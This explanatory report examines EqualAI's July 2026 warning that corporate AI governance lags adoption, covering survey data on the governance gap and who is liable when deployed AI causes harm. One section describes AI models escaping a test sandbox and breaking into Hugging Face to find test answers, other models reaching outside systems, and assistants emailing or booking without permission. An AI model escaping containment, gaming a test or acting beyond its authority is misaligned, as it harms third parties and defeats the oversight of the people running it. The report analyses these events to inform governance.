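# EqualAI's July 2026 warning that AI innovation is outpacing corporate governance

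## What EqualAI said in July 2026, and the events around it

In July 2026 EqualAI, a nonprofit in Washington, DC, warned that companies were adopting artificial intelligence faster than they were learning to govern it. The warning accompanied its new white paper on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps and act through other software, for instance by sending emails or making payments. EqualAI's chief executive, Miriam Vogel, said in an interview for the Fox Business article *AI innovation is outpacing governance, leaving companies exposed, EqualAI warns*, published on 24 July, that innovation was moving at an unprecedented pace and that "governance is not matching that pace".

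Vogel also said that courts increasingly place liability (a legal duty to pay for or put right a harm) on the company that uses an AI system, and less on the company that built the underlying model. She said it often falls on "the person who had the last touch on it", whose data or customer is involved. She thought too many executives assumed that AI failures were somebody else's problem. To show the size of the governance gap, she cited the World Economic Forum's finding that fewer than 1% of companies have strong AI governance and the consultancy McKinsey's finding that fewer than a third have any.

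Her remedy has five parts: visibility into which AI tools a company uses, accountability across its leadership and divisions, putting written principles into practice, feedback loops such as routine testing, and AI literacy among staff and customers. She told Fox Business that most of this work "is not rocket science", only leadership and ordinary good governance applied to a new subject.

### The terms, in one bank

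Suppose a bank buys access to a language model and puts it behind the chat window on its website. The company that built the model is the developer. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system with its own customers and data. At first the system only answers questions about fees and opening hours. Later the bank lets it block a lost card, refund a disputed charge and email a confirmation. The bank is then running an AI agent, whose mistakes can include wrong payments as well as wrong answers.

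AI governance is the set of rules, roles, checks and records by which the bank decides how to use the system and answers for the results. Here it might mean that a named manager approved the chatbot's power to issue refunds and limited it, that somebody reads a sample of conversations each week, that a log records each refund, who received it and on whose authority, and that one person has the right to shut the system off at any hour. A bank that extends the chatbot to every customer without any of this has a governance gap, meaning a difference between how widely it uses AI and how well it governs that use.

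The example is plausible. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in July 2026 that the Fed had seen "a noticeable increase in the use of AI by banks of all sizes", according to *AI Briefing* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Faegre Drinker.

Vogel's description of who ends up liable fully fits the bank. The bank chose what the model could see and do, and both the data and the customer are the bank's. A customer who gets the wrong refund will call the bank, and probably doesn't know who made the model. But the developer controls things that the bank cannot easily inspect. In *The Rules of AI*, a panel discussion held around November 2025 and published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vogel said that companies have not necessarily seen the data behind a model or learned which populations it was designed for, so they do not know for whom it could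 fail. The deployer therefore answers to the customer for a product it only partly understands. Some companies are both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it builds a model and offers it to the public as ChatGPT.

### EqualAI and its interests

EqualAI was founded in 2018 with a narrower purpose than it has now. An older biography, Brookings' *Miriam Vogel*, describes it as a nonprofit created to reduce unconscious bias in AI and promote responsible governance. It now emphasises adoption. A more recent biography, the ASU+GSV Summit's *Miriam Vogel*, says it "enables broader AI adoption through AI literacy" and helps companies and policymakers set up governance frameworks. Vogel is a former associate deputy attorney general of the United States. She also chaired the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress set up to advise the President on AI policy, and co-wrote the book *Governing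 the Machine*.

Calling EqualAI a "nonprofit" can mislead, because it falls under section 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Charity Navigator's *EQUALAI INITIATIVE CORP* lists EqualAI's mission as promoting "the common interest of companies that create or use" AI systems. EqualAI also controls a charity, the EqualAI Charitable Foundation, whose mission, according to Charity Navigator's *Equalai Charitable Foundation*, is to educate the public about safe and effective ways to use AI.

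Nearly all of EqualAI's income comes from companies' membership dues. Siviq, a website that republishes the tax returns of American nonprofits, lists EqualAI's 2024 income as $542,701, of which $500,000 (about 92%) came from dues, $27,500 from contributions and $15,000 from its certification programme. It had five employees, spent $823,431 and ran a deficit of $280,730. Members with voting rights elect the board. Contributors' names are withheld from the public copy of the return. *EQUALAI INC*, an entry in Impala's database of nonprofits, lists one funder for 2024, the Uplift Community Foundation in California, at $50,000. That is more than the total contributions on the return, so at least the amount is doubtful.

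The 2024 return lists Kathy Baxter, Reggie Townsend and Karyn Temple as directors. An older copy of EqualAI's *Leadership* page lists their employers as the software companies Salesforce and SAS, and the Motion Picture Association, respectively. It also lists two executives of LivePerson, which sells customer-service chat software. Both left the board in October 2024.

EqualAI's certification programme, the Badge, trains senior executives to set up and run AI governance. EqualAI ran it with the World Economic Forum, the source of one of the two figures Vogel quoted in July. For the 2023 cohort, EqualAI advertised sessions led by staff of Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, and told prospective members that membership came with reserved places. By 2024 the programme had reached its fifth cohort. EqualAI also publishes playbooks, including the *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026), which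 it describes on the cover as a "blueprint for leveraging AI and safeguarding against liability".

EqualAI sells governance training and membership, so it has an interest in companies believing they need governance. That doesn't settle whether Vogel is right, but it is a reason to check her figures and her account of the courts against sources that sell nothing, or at least sell something different.

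EqualAI's interest is also more complicated than wanting more members. Its dues-paying members include both companies that create AI and companies that use it, so a message that puts responsibility on deployers suits some members better than others. A software company that sells AI products might welcome it more than a hospital group would. There is no sign that this shaped what Vogel said, and her point about "last touch" may simply be a fair reading of the cases.

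One of her remarks does look weaker in this light. She told Fox Business that the leading organisations had "all come to this independently" and now largely agreed on best practice. But EqualAI exists partly to produce such agreement. It refers in its tax return to alignment on AI governance through standard setting, and it brings executives together in courses, summits and joint papers, so it probably created some of the consensus itself. The practices may still be good, but their popularity among companies that EqualAI has brought together is weak evidence of that.

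### The white paper

Fox Business says that EqualAI released a white paper on AI governance and deployment in the week of the interview, but doesn't give its title. The paper was probably *Agentic AI Governance: A Practitioner Roadmap for Deploying Agentic AI*, an EqualAI white paper that Vogel linked to three months later in an article for Fortune magazine, *EqualAI CEO* (2026). Its subject fits, since the July interview was also about governing agents in companies that deploy them. The match is not certain, because Vogel wrote on 31 October that the roadmap had come out of a simulated crisis for which EqualAI had "recently" convened senior executives. If the roadmap was the July paper, that exercise was at least three months old by then, though "recently" can cover that long.

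Vogel describes those who took part only as senior executives who develop and deploy agents. EqualAI has worked this way before. *An Insider's Guide to Designing and Operationalizing a Responsible AI Governance Framework*, an earlier white paper, had co-authors who included graduates of the Badge programme from Verizon, Amazon's cloud business AWS and LivePerson. Three of them discussed it on *In AI We Trust?*, the EqualAI podcast that Vogel hosts. EqualAI has five employees and can hardly know how large companies run their AI except through the people who do it. Relying on them gives its advice some practical grounding, but it also means that the advice comes from companies describing their own good practice.

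The known details of the roadmap's content come from Vogel's statements in the July interview and the October article. The five areas are the ones she listed to a reporter, and the paper may divide the subject differently.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Three days before Vogel spoke, OpenAI announced that AI models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Fox Business focused its story on the announcement.

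The test measured how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. To find the limits of its models' abilities, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out, reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the models "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

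The main break-in at Hugging Face took place over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company did not know which model was behind it. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. By then it had closed the weaknesses used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and told the police. AI helped detect the break-in, and AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the intruder's actions.

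OpenAI's part of the containment came later. One of its security alerts went off on 19 July, a week after that weekend, while the agents were still active inside its research network. Its investigators connected the activity with the break-in the next day, and the company disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It tightened its infrastructure, even though this slowed research, and deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. Vogel's interview took place in the week of the disclosure, when the break-in was already more than ten days old.

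The two companies were friendly in public. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help. He concluded that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. OpenAI still faced considerable pressure to give a fuller account. When Hugging Face published a 23-page technical report at the end of the month, Fortune (2026) called the incident "the first significant autonomous AI hack". On 30 July the AI developer Anthropic reported, after reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs, that three of its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. According to Faegre Drinker, a setup error had given those models live internet access although their instructions said they were in a closed simulation.

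OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account and was more critical of the company than the July statement had been. It called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. It attributed most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and a smaller part to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. It also disclosed that an internal team had seen agents getting unauthorised internet access as early as late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how much that mattered, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

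### From a developer's test to ordinary companies

Vogel used the incident to argue for stronger expectations "across the board", and extended the argument to hospitals, banks and other companies that deploy agents. That is a long step, because nobody in the incident was a deployer in her sense. OpenAI built the models, ran them and set the conditions of the test, while Hugging Face was the victim of a system it had neither bought nor switched on. If the incident has a lesson about who should answer for an AI system's behaviour, it is that the developer should. Most of the policy debate that month also focused on developers. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test the most advanced models before release, and by 17 July Bloomberg News was reporting that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models.

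The test conditions also differed from those in which most companies use these models. OpenAI had left out the protections that surround its commercial products. When it later measured how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, it found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and the software that normally controls the model could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A bank's AI customer-service agent works with at least some of those protections and isn't asked to hack anything. The incident shows what capable models can do when the safeguards are off and the task appears impossible, but it provides little direct evidence of how well companies that deploy AI govern it.

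Some of it does carry over, though. The hundredfold figure describes ChatGPT's own instructions and controls. A company that builds its own agent on a bought-in model often writes the instructions and decides which tools the agent may use, so part of the protection depends on that company. The figure also doesn't show how often the model misbehaves without protection. In an invented example, if an unprotected model misbehaved in one run out of five, a hundredfold improvement would still leave one run in 500, which is a lot for a company that runs an agent thousands of times a day. A test designed to provoke hacking is a poor guide to the rate in a call centre, but the arithmetic is a reason not to assume the safeguards are enough.

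OpenAI also missed early signs. One team noticed something odd in May, but the people deciding in July whether to continue did not learn of its significance. OpenAI has since written clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which team must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. These are questions of accountability and feedback, two of Vogel's five areas, and they arose at a company with far more AI expertise than almost any deployer. This suggests that technical skill does not by itself produce good escalation. It is less clear that an ordinary company would benefit from adopting OpenAI's written policies, since OpenAI already had a safety committee and a written framework for dangerous capabilities when this happened.

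When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need one. Making that choice is a governance decision for a company that uses AI, though it is closer to emergency planning than to anything on Vogel's list.

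Vogel addressed this difficulty in the same interview. She granted that the incident was "an issue for a development company", but said that most consumers encounter AI through companies that have deployed it, in health care, finance, social media and infrastructure, and that this is where the trouble "is playing out and will continue to play out". This is a sound reason to pay attention to deployers. If a bank's agent handles a million conversations, a mundane but frequent error there could do more total harm than one dramatic escape from a laboratory. But her argument is about how often people encounter AI. Showing what goes wrong in those encounters requires separate evidence, which the Hugging Face incident cannot provide.

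Her case does not really depend on the incident. More than six months earlier, at the Council on Foreign Relations, she said that companies need a top executive responsible for AI, that they cannot audit systems they do not know they have, that principles must not "live as a PDF", and that staff need education. She did not improvise the July warning for the occasion, since it largely repeated this argument and added a news story, and the incident therefore gave the argument publicity but not much proof.

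In her October Fortune article, Vogel described a personal AI assistant called Instinct that sent an email in an investor's name without asking her. Another investor asked the same assistant to look for open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee. Both incidents are much closer to what the bank in the example has to worry about than a break-in at Hugging Face. Vogel also cited a public record kept by the security firm Manifold, which counted 59 incidents with AI agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and a security control had detected only 11 of the 59. Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject, and its count can't be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many agents were running.

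## How large the governance gap is

The two figures Vogel cited suggest that almost no company governs AI well and that most do not govern it at all. The first claim is true if governing AI well means meeting a very demanding standard. The second is probably wrong, because as many as nine in ten companies say they have some AI policy when researchers ask only about that. Survey results differ mostly because each survey uses a different standard for what counts as governance, and much of the remaining difference comes from who was asked.

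Both figures are snapshots, so they can't show that innovation is "outpacing" governance. A company can govern AI badly and still be improving its governance faster than it adopts new tools. Testing the claim requires measuring both innovation and governance on at least two dates, and such measurements are much scarcer than snapshots.

### Fewer than 1% with "strong" governance

This figure comes from *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a playbook by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Accenture. It is based on a 2025 survey of 1,500 companies by Accenture and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). The researchers placed each company on a four-stage scale of "responsible AI", which covers governance and related work on matters such as fairness and privacy. The figure is therefore not the share of companies that answered yes to a question about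 strong governance.

At stage 1 a company's efforts are ad hoc. At stage 2 it has a strategy and a framework but has barely begun to implement them. At stage 3 it has systematically introduced a range of measures but lacks robust ways to anticipate risks. At stage 4 it has everything in full operation, anticipates risks, and deals with outside stakeholders and risks among its suppliers and customers. In 2025 the researchers put 14% of companies at stage 1, 67% at stage 2 and 19% at stage 3. Fewer than 1% (fewer than 15 of the 1,500) were at stage 4.

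The number is right, but "strong" is an imprecise name for stage 4. If the bank with the refund chatbot had its named manager, weekly checks and refund log in place, most people would call its governance strong, but it would probably be at stage 3, along with almost a fifth of the sample. Fox Business paraphrased Vogel on both figures instead of quoting her, so the wording may be the reporter's.

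Stronger evidence for her case is that 81% of companies were at the first two stages, where governance exists mostly on paper or not at all. In North America, the figure was 86%. Accenture sells advice on responsible AI, so it benefits from a scale that places almost no companies at the top stage. But the stage definitions are public, and readers who think stage 4 demands too much can use the figures for the lower stages.

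### Fewer than a third with "any" governance

The closest match in McKinsey's published work is its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Between December 2025 and January 2026, McKinsey surveyed people responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations. It used their answers to score the organisations on four levels in five areas, including governance. About 30% reached level 3 or higher in governance, and the shares were similar for strategy and for controls over AI agents.

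Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, describes companies at level 3 as having all necessary practices in place. Even a company at level 1 has developed some basic practices. The 70% below level 3 therefore include many companies with a policy, a committee and a half-finished set of controls.

The AI Index also reports that only 11% of organisations had no responsible AI policies in 2025, which nearly contradicts Vogel's figure. The two reports seem to describe the same survey, since their average scores, shares of companies with incidents and leading risks all agree. If so, the survey found that about 30% of organisations have all the necessary practices and about 89% have some policy, and neither finding matches the claim that fewer than a third have any governance.

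She may have had another document in mind, though none of the following candidates supports the word "any". According to Fox Business, she dated the finding to "last year", and McKinsey's survey was still under way when 2025 ended, so she may have meant an earlier edition, in which the average score was 2.0 out of 4 rather than 2.3. McKinsey's *The AI reckoning*, an article for boards, says that fewer than 25% of companies have structured AI policies with board approval. The closest wording is in EY's *How are organizations addressing AI risks to reshape their governance?*, which reports that fewer than one-third of respondents have a "well-defined AI governance model".

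### A policy, an owner, a control or full maturity

Results from other surveys fall across the whole range between these figures. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, used the loosest test, counting organisations that were "working on" AI governance. Even among those that did not yet use AI, 30% said they were. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) asked separately about policies and the checks that should follow from them, as did a survey by Arctera, which sells software for archiving and supervising business communications. Arctera surveyed 500 people with a say in compliance decisions in finance, health care and energy, according to Enterprise DNA.

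AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* draws on a sample of just over 200 professionals. Deloitte asked 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries whether they had a mature model for governing AI agents.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity, instead reads what companies disclose. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) describes its results for 1,000 companies. In a further report, the foundation and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, looked for specific safeguards and found few, according to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report*.

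| What a company needs in order to count | Share | Source | Seller of governance products or advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business function with primary responsibility for AI governance | about 90% | Stanford HAI | McKinsey, its survey partner, sells advice |
| Any responsible AI policy | 89% | Stanford HAI | As above |
| Some work on AI governance | 77% | *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* | Yes, training and certification |
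| A policy on using AI | 75% | Gradient Flow | Unclear |
| Core policies, training and review steps | 55% | Enterprise DNA, on Arctera's survey | Yes, compliance software |
| A published AI strategy or guidelines | 48% | Fowler | The foundation's parent company sells compliance products |
| Monitoring of live AI systems | 48% | Gradient Flow | Unclear |
| An AI governance policy | 43% | AI, Data & Analytics Network | Mainly events and publishing |
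| All necessary governance practices | about 30% | McKinsey | Yes, advice |
| A mature model for governing AI agents | 21% | Deloitte | Yes, advice |
| Records and controls that would prove the policies work | 19% | Enterprise DNA, on Arctera's survey | Yes, compliance software |
| A policy that ensures human supervision of AI | 12% | Digital Watch | As for Fowler |
| Full, anticipatory responsible AI | under 1% | World Economic Forum | Accenture, its partner, sells advice |

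The rows come from different samples, so the differences between them mean little. Three surveys asked the same companies about more than one threshold, which makes comparisons within each survey more reliable. In Gradient Flow's sample, 75% had a usage policy, 54% had a plan for responding to incidents, and 48% monitored their live systems for problems such as errors and misuse. Among small companies, only 9% did this monitoring. In Arctera's survey, 55% had the core policies, but 19% had the logging and other controls needed to prove that those policies worked.

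Fowler's figures fall in the same way. She reported that 48% of 1,000 companies had an AI strategy or guidelines. Of that group, 76% had management oversight, and 41% either let employees see the policy or required them to acknowledge it. This means that about 36% of all the companies had management oversight, and perhaps 20% could show that their staff had access to the policy.

In these samples, having a policy is one and a half to three times as common as having a control that works. This supports Vogel's complaint about principles that remain in a document. It also suggests that the usual headline question, whether a company has an AI policy, is a poor measure of the gap. The bank could answer yes with a policy that reads "refunds must be appropriate", but that policy would not stop the chatbot from refunding the wrong customer.

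Estimates vary widely even on whether companies have assigned responsibility for AI governance. In McKinsey's survey, only 5% of organisations said that no business function had primary responsibility for it. Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it* reported that when the Thomson Reuters Foundation's project examined almost 3,000 companies, only 31% could show a dedicated team or resource. The figures differ partly because having a dedicated team or resource is a stricter test, since a security department can be responsible for AI without having anyone who works on it full-time. The rest of the difference probably comes from the method. McKinsey asked people who work on AI governance, who are easiest to find in companies that have some governance in place, while the foundation could count only what companies disclosed.

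Surveys of insiders probably overstate governance, and counts of disclosures understate it because they miss controls that companies don't make public. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* found that 16% of 3,048 US companies disclosed a director with specialised AI skills, but the share that have one is presumably higher. For basics such as an AI policy or a person responsible for AI, the true share likely lies between the survey and disclosure figures.

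Commercial interest also matters, though perhaps less than expected. Arctera sells the kind of record-keeping it found missing, so its 19% figure deserves caution. But the IAPP, which sells training in AI governance, published one of the most favorable figures in the table, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity, published some of the least favorable. Any influence from sellers probably affects the choice of question and headline more than the answers. The World Economic Forum put the figure of under 1% in its summary and mentioned the growth of stage 3 only later, but McKinsey, which sells advice, began its list of findings with the improvement.

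Executives' own answers also suggest a large shortfall. In a survey of nearly 1,000 US business leaders in early 2026, 78% lacked full confidence that their company could pass an independent audit of its AI governance, according to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*. A careful manager might lack full confidence even at a well-run company, but people seldom have a motive to understate their own employer's readiness.

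### Whether use is growing faster than governance

All of these gaps show how far governance falls short at one moment. In her remark about pace, Vogel claims that the shortfall is growing, or at least that governance is not catching up. In a 2026 survey by IBM, which sells AI governance software, 77% of technology executives said that adoption was outpacing governance. Their impression of the trend carries some weight because they see their own companies from the inside, but they could give the same answer even if the gap were large but not growing.

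Board attention to AI offers a rough test of the gap. The US National Association of Corporate Directors' *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) found that over 62% of directors' boards set aside time for full-board discussions of AI in 2025, up from 28% in 2023. McKinsey's annual survey, updated by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) in *The state of AI in 2026*, shows that the share of organisations using AI in at least one business function rose from 55% in 2023 to 88% in 2025.

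Board attention to AI grew by a factor of 2.2 and AI use by only 1.6, but the gap between them barely narrowed, from 27 percentage points to 26, because board attention started from a lower base. Had it started at 10% and grown at the same rate, it would have reached 22%, and the gap would have widened from 45 points to 66. The comparison is only illustrative, because NACD surveys US public companies, McKinsey's sample is global, and McKinsey tightened its question in 2025 from adoption to regular use. Boards can also discuss AI without governing it.

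On the simplest measures, governance has been catching up with AI use. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and the share with no function in charge of governance fell from 9% to 5%. AI use rose from 78% to 88% over the same year, so policies spread slightly faster than AI did, by 13 points against 10, and the two are now about equally common. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Governance of AI* (2025) reports that 31% of respondents said AI was not on their board's agenda, down 14 points from the previous edition of the survey. The survey covered 695 directors and executives in 56 countries, according to Deloitte's *Progress on AI in the boardroom but room to accelerate*.

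The reported 17% growth in "AI-specific governance roles" in 2025 should not be used as evidence of progress, because it isn't based on a count of jobs. The figure comes from Stanford HAI's summary, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, repeated it as evidence that the profession is maturing rapidly, which may well be true. The underlying chart shows the share of organisations in which a specialised AI governance role has primary responsibility for AI governance, which rose from 14% to 17%. A company that moved responsibility from its data team to one new manager would raise this share, while a company that added ten people to an existing AI governance team would not.

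Deeper measures of governance have moved more slowly. McKinsey's average maturity score rose from 2.0 to 2.3. On the World Economic Forum's scale, the share of companies at stage 3 rose from 14% in 2024 to 19% in 2025, but the share at stage 1 also rose, from 8% to 14%, and the middle shrank. The 2025 sample was 50% larger than the 2024 sample, so some of this may reflect different companies. It could also mean that companies new to AI had no governance while early adopters matured, in which case two opposite trends would not be visible in the average.

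At least one measure got worse. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) found that 17.6% of organisations could not tell whether their staff were using unapproved AI tools (shadow AI), up from 6.3% a year earlier. AvePoint, which sells software for tracking such use, paid for the research. The rise may partly reflect more honest answers, since managers who have learned how many tools contain AI have more reason to answer "don't know". But even then, companies were starting from a worse position than they had thought.

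Companies have also changed how they use AI, which a yes-or-no measure of adoption misses. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of organisations using AI barely rose, from 88% to 89%. Tinkoff and colleagues found that, among organisations using AI, the share scaling it across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44% in the same period. The share scaling AI agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

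A company's governance gap can grow while its governance stays the same if it gives its AI riskier tasks. When a bank's chatbot only answers questions about opening hours, a policy and an occasional check on its answers might be enough. Once the bank lets the chatbot issue refunds, the same policy leaves most of the new risk uncovered. Surveys taken before and after the change would both count the bank as an AI user with a policy, so its governance gap would seem unchanged.

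The warning about pace is most plausible for AI agents at large companies, which is close to the subject of EqualAI's white paper, but this is also where there is the least evidence. Tinkoff and colleagues provide figures for the use of agents at two points in time. McKinsey added controls over agents to its governance survey only in the latest edition, so there is no earlier figure to compare with its finding that about 30% have all the necessary practices. The same survey found that 44% of organisations considered unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk and 29% were actively reducing it. That question was also new, so it shows a gap at one point in time but not whether the gap is growing. A widening gap is likely because the use of agents is growing fast and controls are incomplete, but it remains unproven, and a second round of these surveys could show whether it is happening.

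Governance of AI use in general has kept up better than Vogel's remark suggests. Policies and formal responsibility have kept pace with adoption, while working controls still lag, though the gap has perhaps stayed about the same. Stanford HAI came closer to Vogel's view, concluding that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with deployment. It also conceded that no standardised data exist for tracking progress on fairness, privacy and explainability over time.

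### Incident counts

Public counts of AI incidents have risen steeply, as one might expect if governance were falling behind. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Stanford HAI uses these figures in the AI Index. Human editors check each submission, which makes the records fairly reliable but skews them towards English-language news and prominent cases.

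The trouble is that three different things can push the total up:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harmful failures per use × share of failures that reach the database

Only the middle term is much evidence of how carefully people use AI. If AI use grew by 30% in a year and journalists and the public became 20% more likely to report a failure, the count would rise by 56%, slightly more than the actual 55%, with no change in how often AI fails. If use doubled and reporting stayed the same, a 55% rise would mean that failures per use had fallen by over a fifth. Nobody has good enough figures for the first and last terms to tell which happened, so we can't tell from the total whether governance is getting worse. The harm is real in either case, and a society with twice as many failures has a bigger problem even if each use is safer.

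Many of the incidents also have nothing to do with corporate governance. The AI Index describes three cases from 2025, none of which an AI inventory at a hospital or a bank would have prevented. In one, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic output. In another, fraudsters used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to deceive his fans. In the third, fraudsters copied the website of a bankrupt fabric retailer.

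Automated counting produces much larger totals. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports in many languages. It logged 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in the whole of 2025. One entry, OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), is based on coverage of a report on breaches of APIs, the connections through which programs exchange data. According to the monitor's explanation, the article does not report a specific AI incident. The monitor also collects hazards, so the chart in the AI Index may well leave this entry out. The entry still shows how news about risk can end up in the same system as news about harm.

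Companies' own answers show a flatter trend. The share that had an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, even though more of them were using AI. Among the companies that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. McKinsey takes this as a sign that preparedness is not keeping pace. But 8% of about 500 organisations is only about 40, so a few answers could have produced much of the shift. The steady 8% is not very reassuring either, because a company that does not monitor its systems will have few incidents to report.

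Manifold's record of incidents with AI agents, which Vogel cited in October, is closer to her subject but even harder to read as a trend. It goes back to July 2025, and 42 of its 59 incidents came to light in the four months before its launch, which is more than ten a month, compared with fewer than two a month before then. But the use of agents was growing quickly in the same period, and the OpenAI and Hugging Face affair had made such incidents newsworthy. A company compiling a record in October 2026 will also tend to find recent cases more easily than old ones. Manifold gains from a long list because, as SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026) reported, it sells software that detects and responds to threats involving AI agents. Another vendor, PointGuard AI, counted nearly 80 significant AI security incidents across 2025 and 2026,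 using a definition that covers more than agents.

In one respect, though, the record understates both the number of incidents and the delay. If Manifold's median delay of 70 days is typical, many incidents from August and September were still unknown when its list appeared. The slowest cases, which would lengthen the median, were the most likely to be missing.

Security controls detected only 11 of the 59 incidents (19%), but that share probably understates how often controls catch failures. When a control stops an agent early, the company can fix the problem quietly and has little reason to publish it. The failures that become public are disproportionately those that controls missed and that a customer or outside researcher noticed. Still, at least 48 incidents got past whatever controls were in place, often for weeks, which is some evidence of poor monitoring in those cases.

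## Who is liable when a company's AI system causes harm

Companies that use AI are often liable for the harm it does, as Vogel says, but the cases so far don't show courts moving that liability away from developers. In the best-known ruling against a company that used AI, the customer had sued only that company, so the tribunal didn't have to choose between it and the developer. In the leading US case on AI hiring tools, the only defendant is the software vendor. Lawsuits by families over deaths connected with chatbots have mostly been against the companies that built them.

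Vogel's weaker claim, that the party with the last touch often ends up liable, is probably true. Fox Business also paraphrases her as making a stronger claim, that courts increasingly hold the deployer liable rather than the developer, but it cites no case. Good evidence for the stronger claim would be a rising number of rulings each year in which a court had both companies before it and held only the deployer liable.

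### How a company comes to be liable

The bank could be liable for its refund chatbot's mistakes on several legal grounds, and the injured person has to prove something different for each.

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. In California, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". Suppose the bank lets its untested agent block cards, and the agent strands a customer abroad. The customer would have to show that the bank was careless and that its carelessness caused a loss it could have foreseen. The customer could also try suing the developer, but that would be harder because the developer never dealt with the customer and the bank chose what the agent could do.

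Misrepresentation is a false or misleading statement that someone relies on and loses money as a result. Liability for it often falls on the deployer, because the deployer communicates with the customer. But developers also make statements to the public, such as that a product is safe for teenagers.

Under US discrimination law, an employer can be liable for a practice that looks neutral but screens out far more people of one race, sex or age group than another, even if nobody intended it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The employer can defend the practice by showing a good enough business reason for it. Hiring software fits such claims well because it applies the same rule to thousands of people and leaves data behind.

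Product liability makes the manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, often even if the manufacturer was careful. It is the most natural basis for holding an AI developer liable, but whether software counts as a product is still disputed in the United States.

Contract law determines whether a bank must keep a promise its chatbot made to a customer and how much of the cost the bank can pass on to the chatbot's vendor.

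Two companies can be liable for the same harm, and the injured person can usually sue either or both. A ruling against a deployer is therefore very weak evidence about whether the developer would also have been liable.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The ruling that most clearly supports Vogel is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund. One of its employees admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

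Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. He found that the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

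He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (On the decision's own figures the damages should have been C$670.88, because two of its sums are each out by C$10.)

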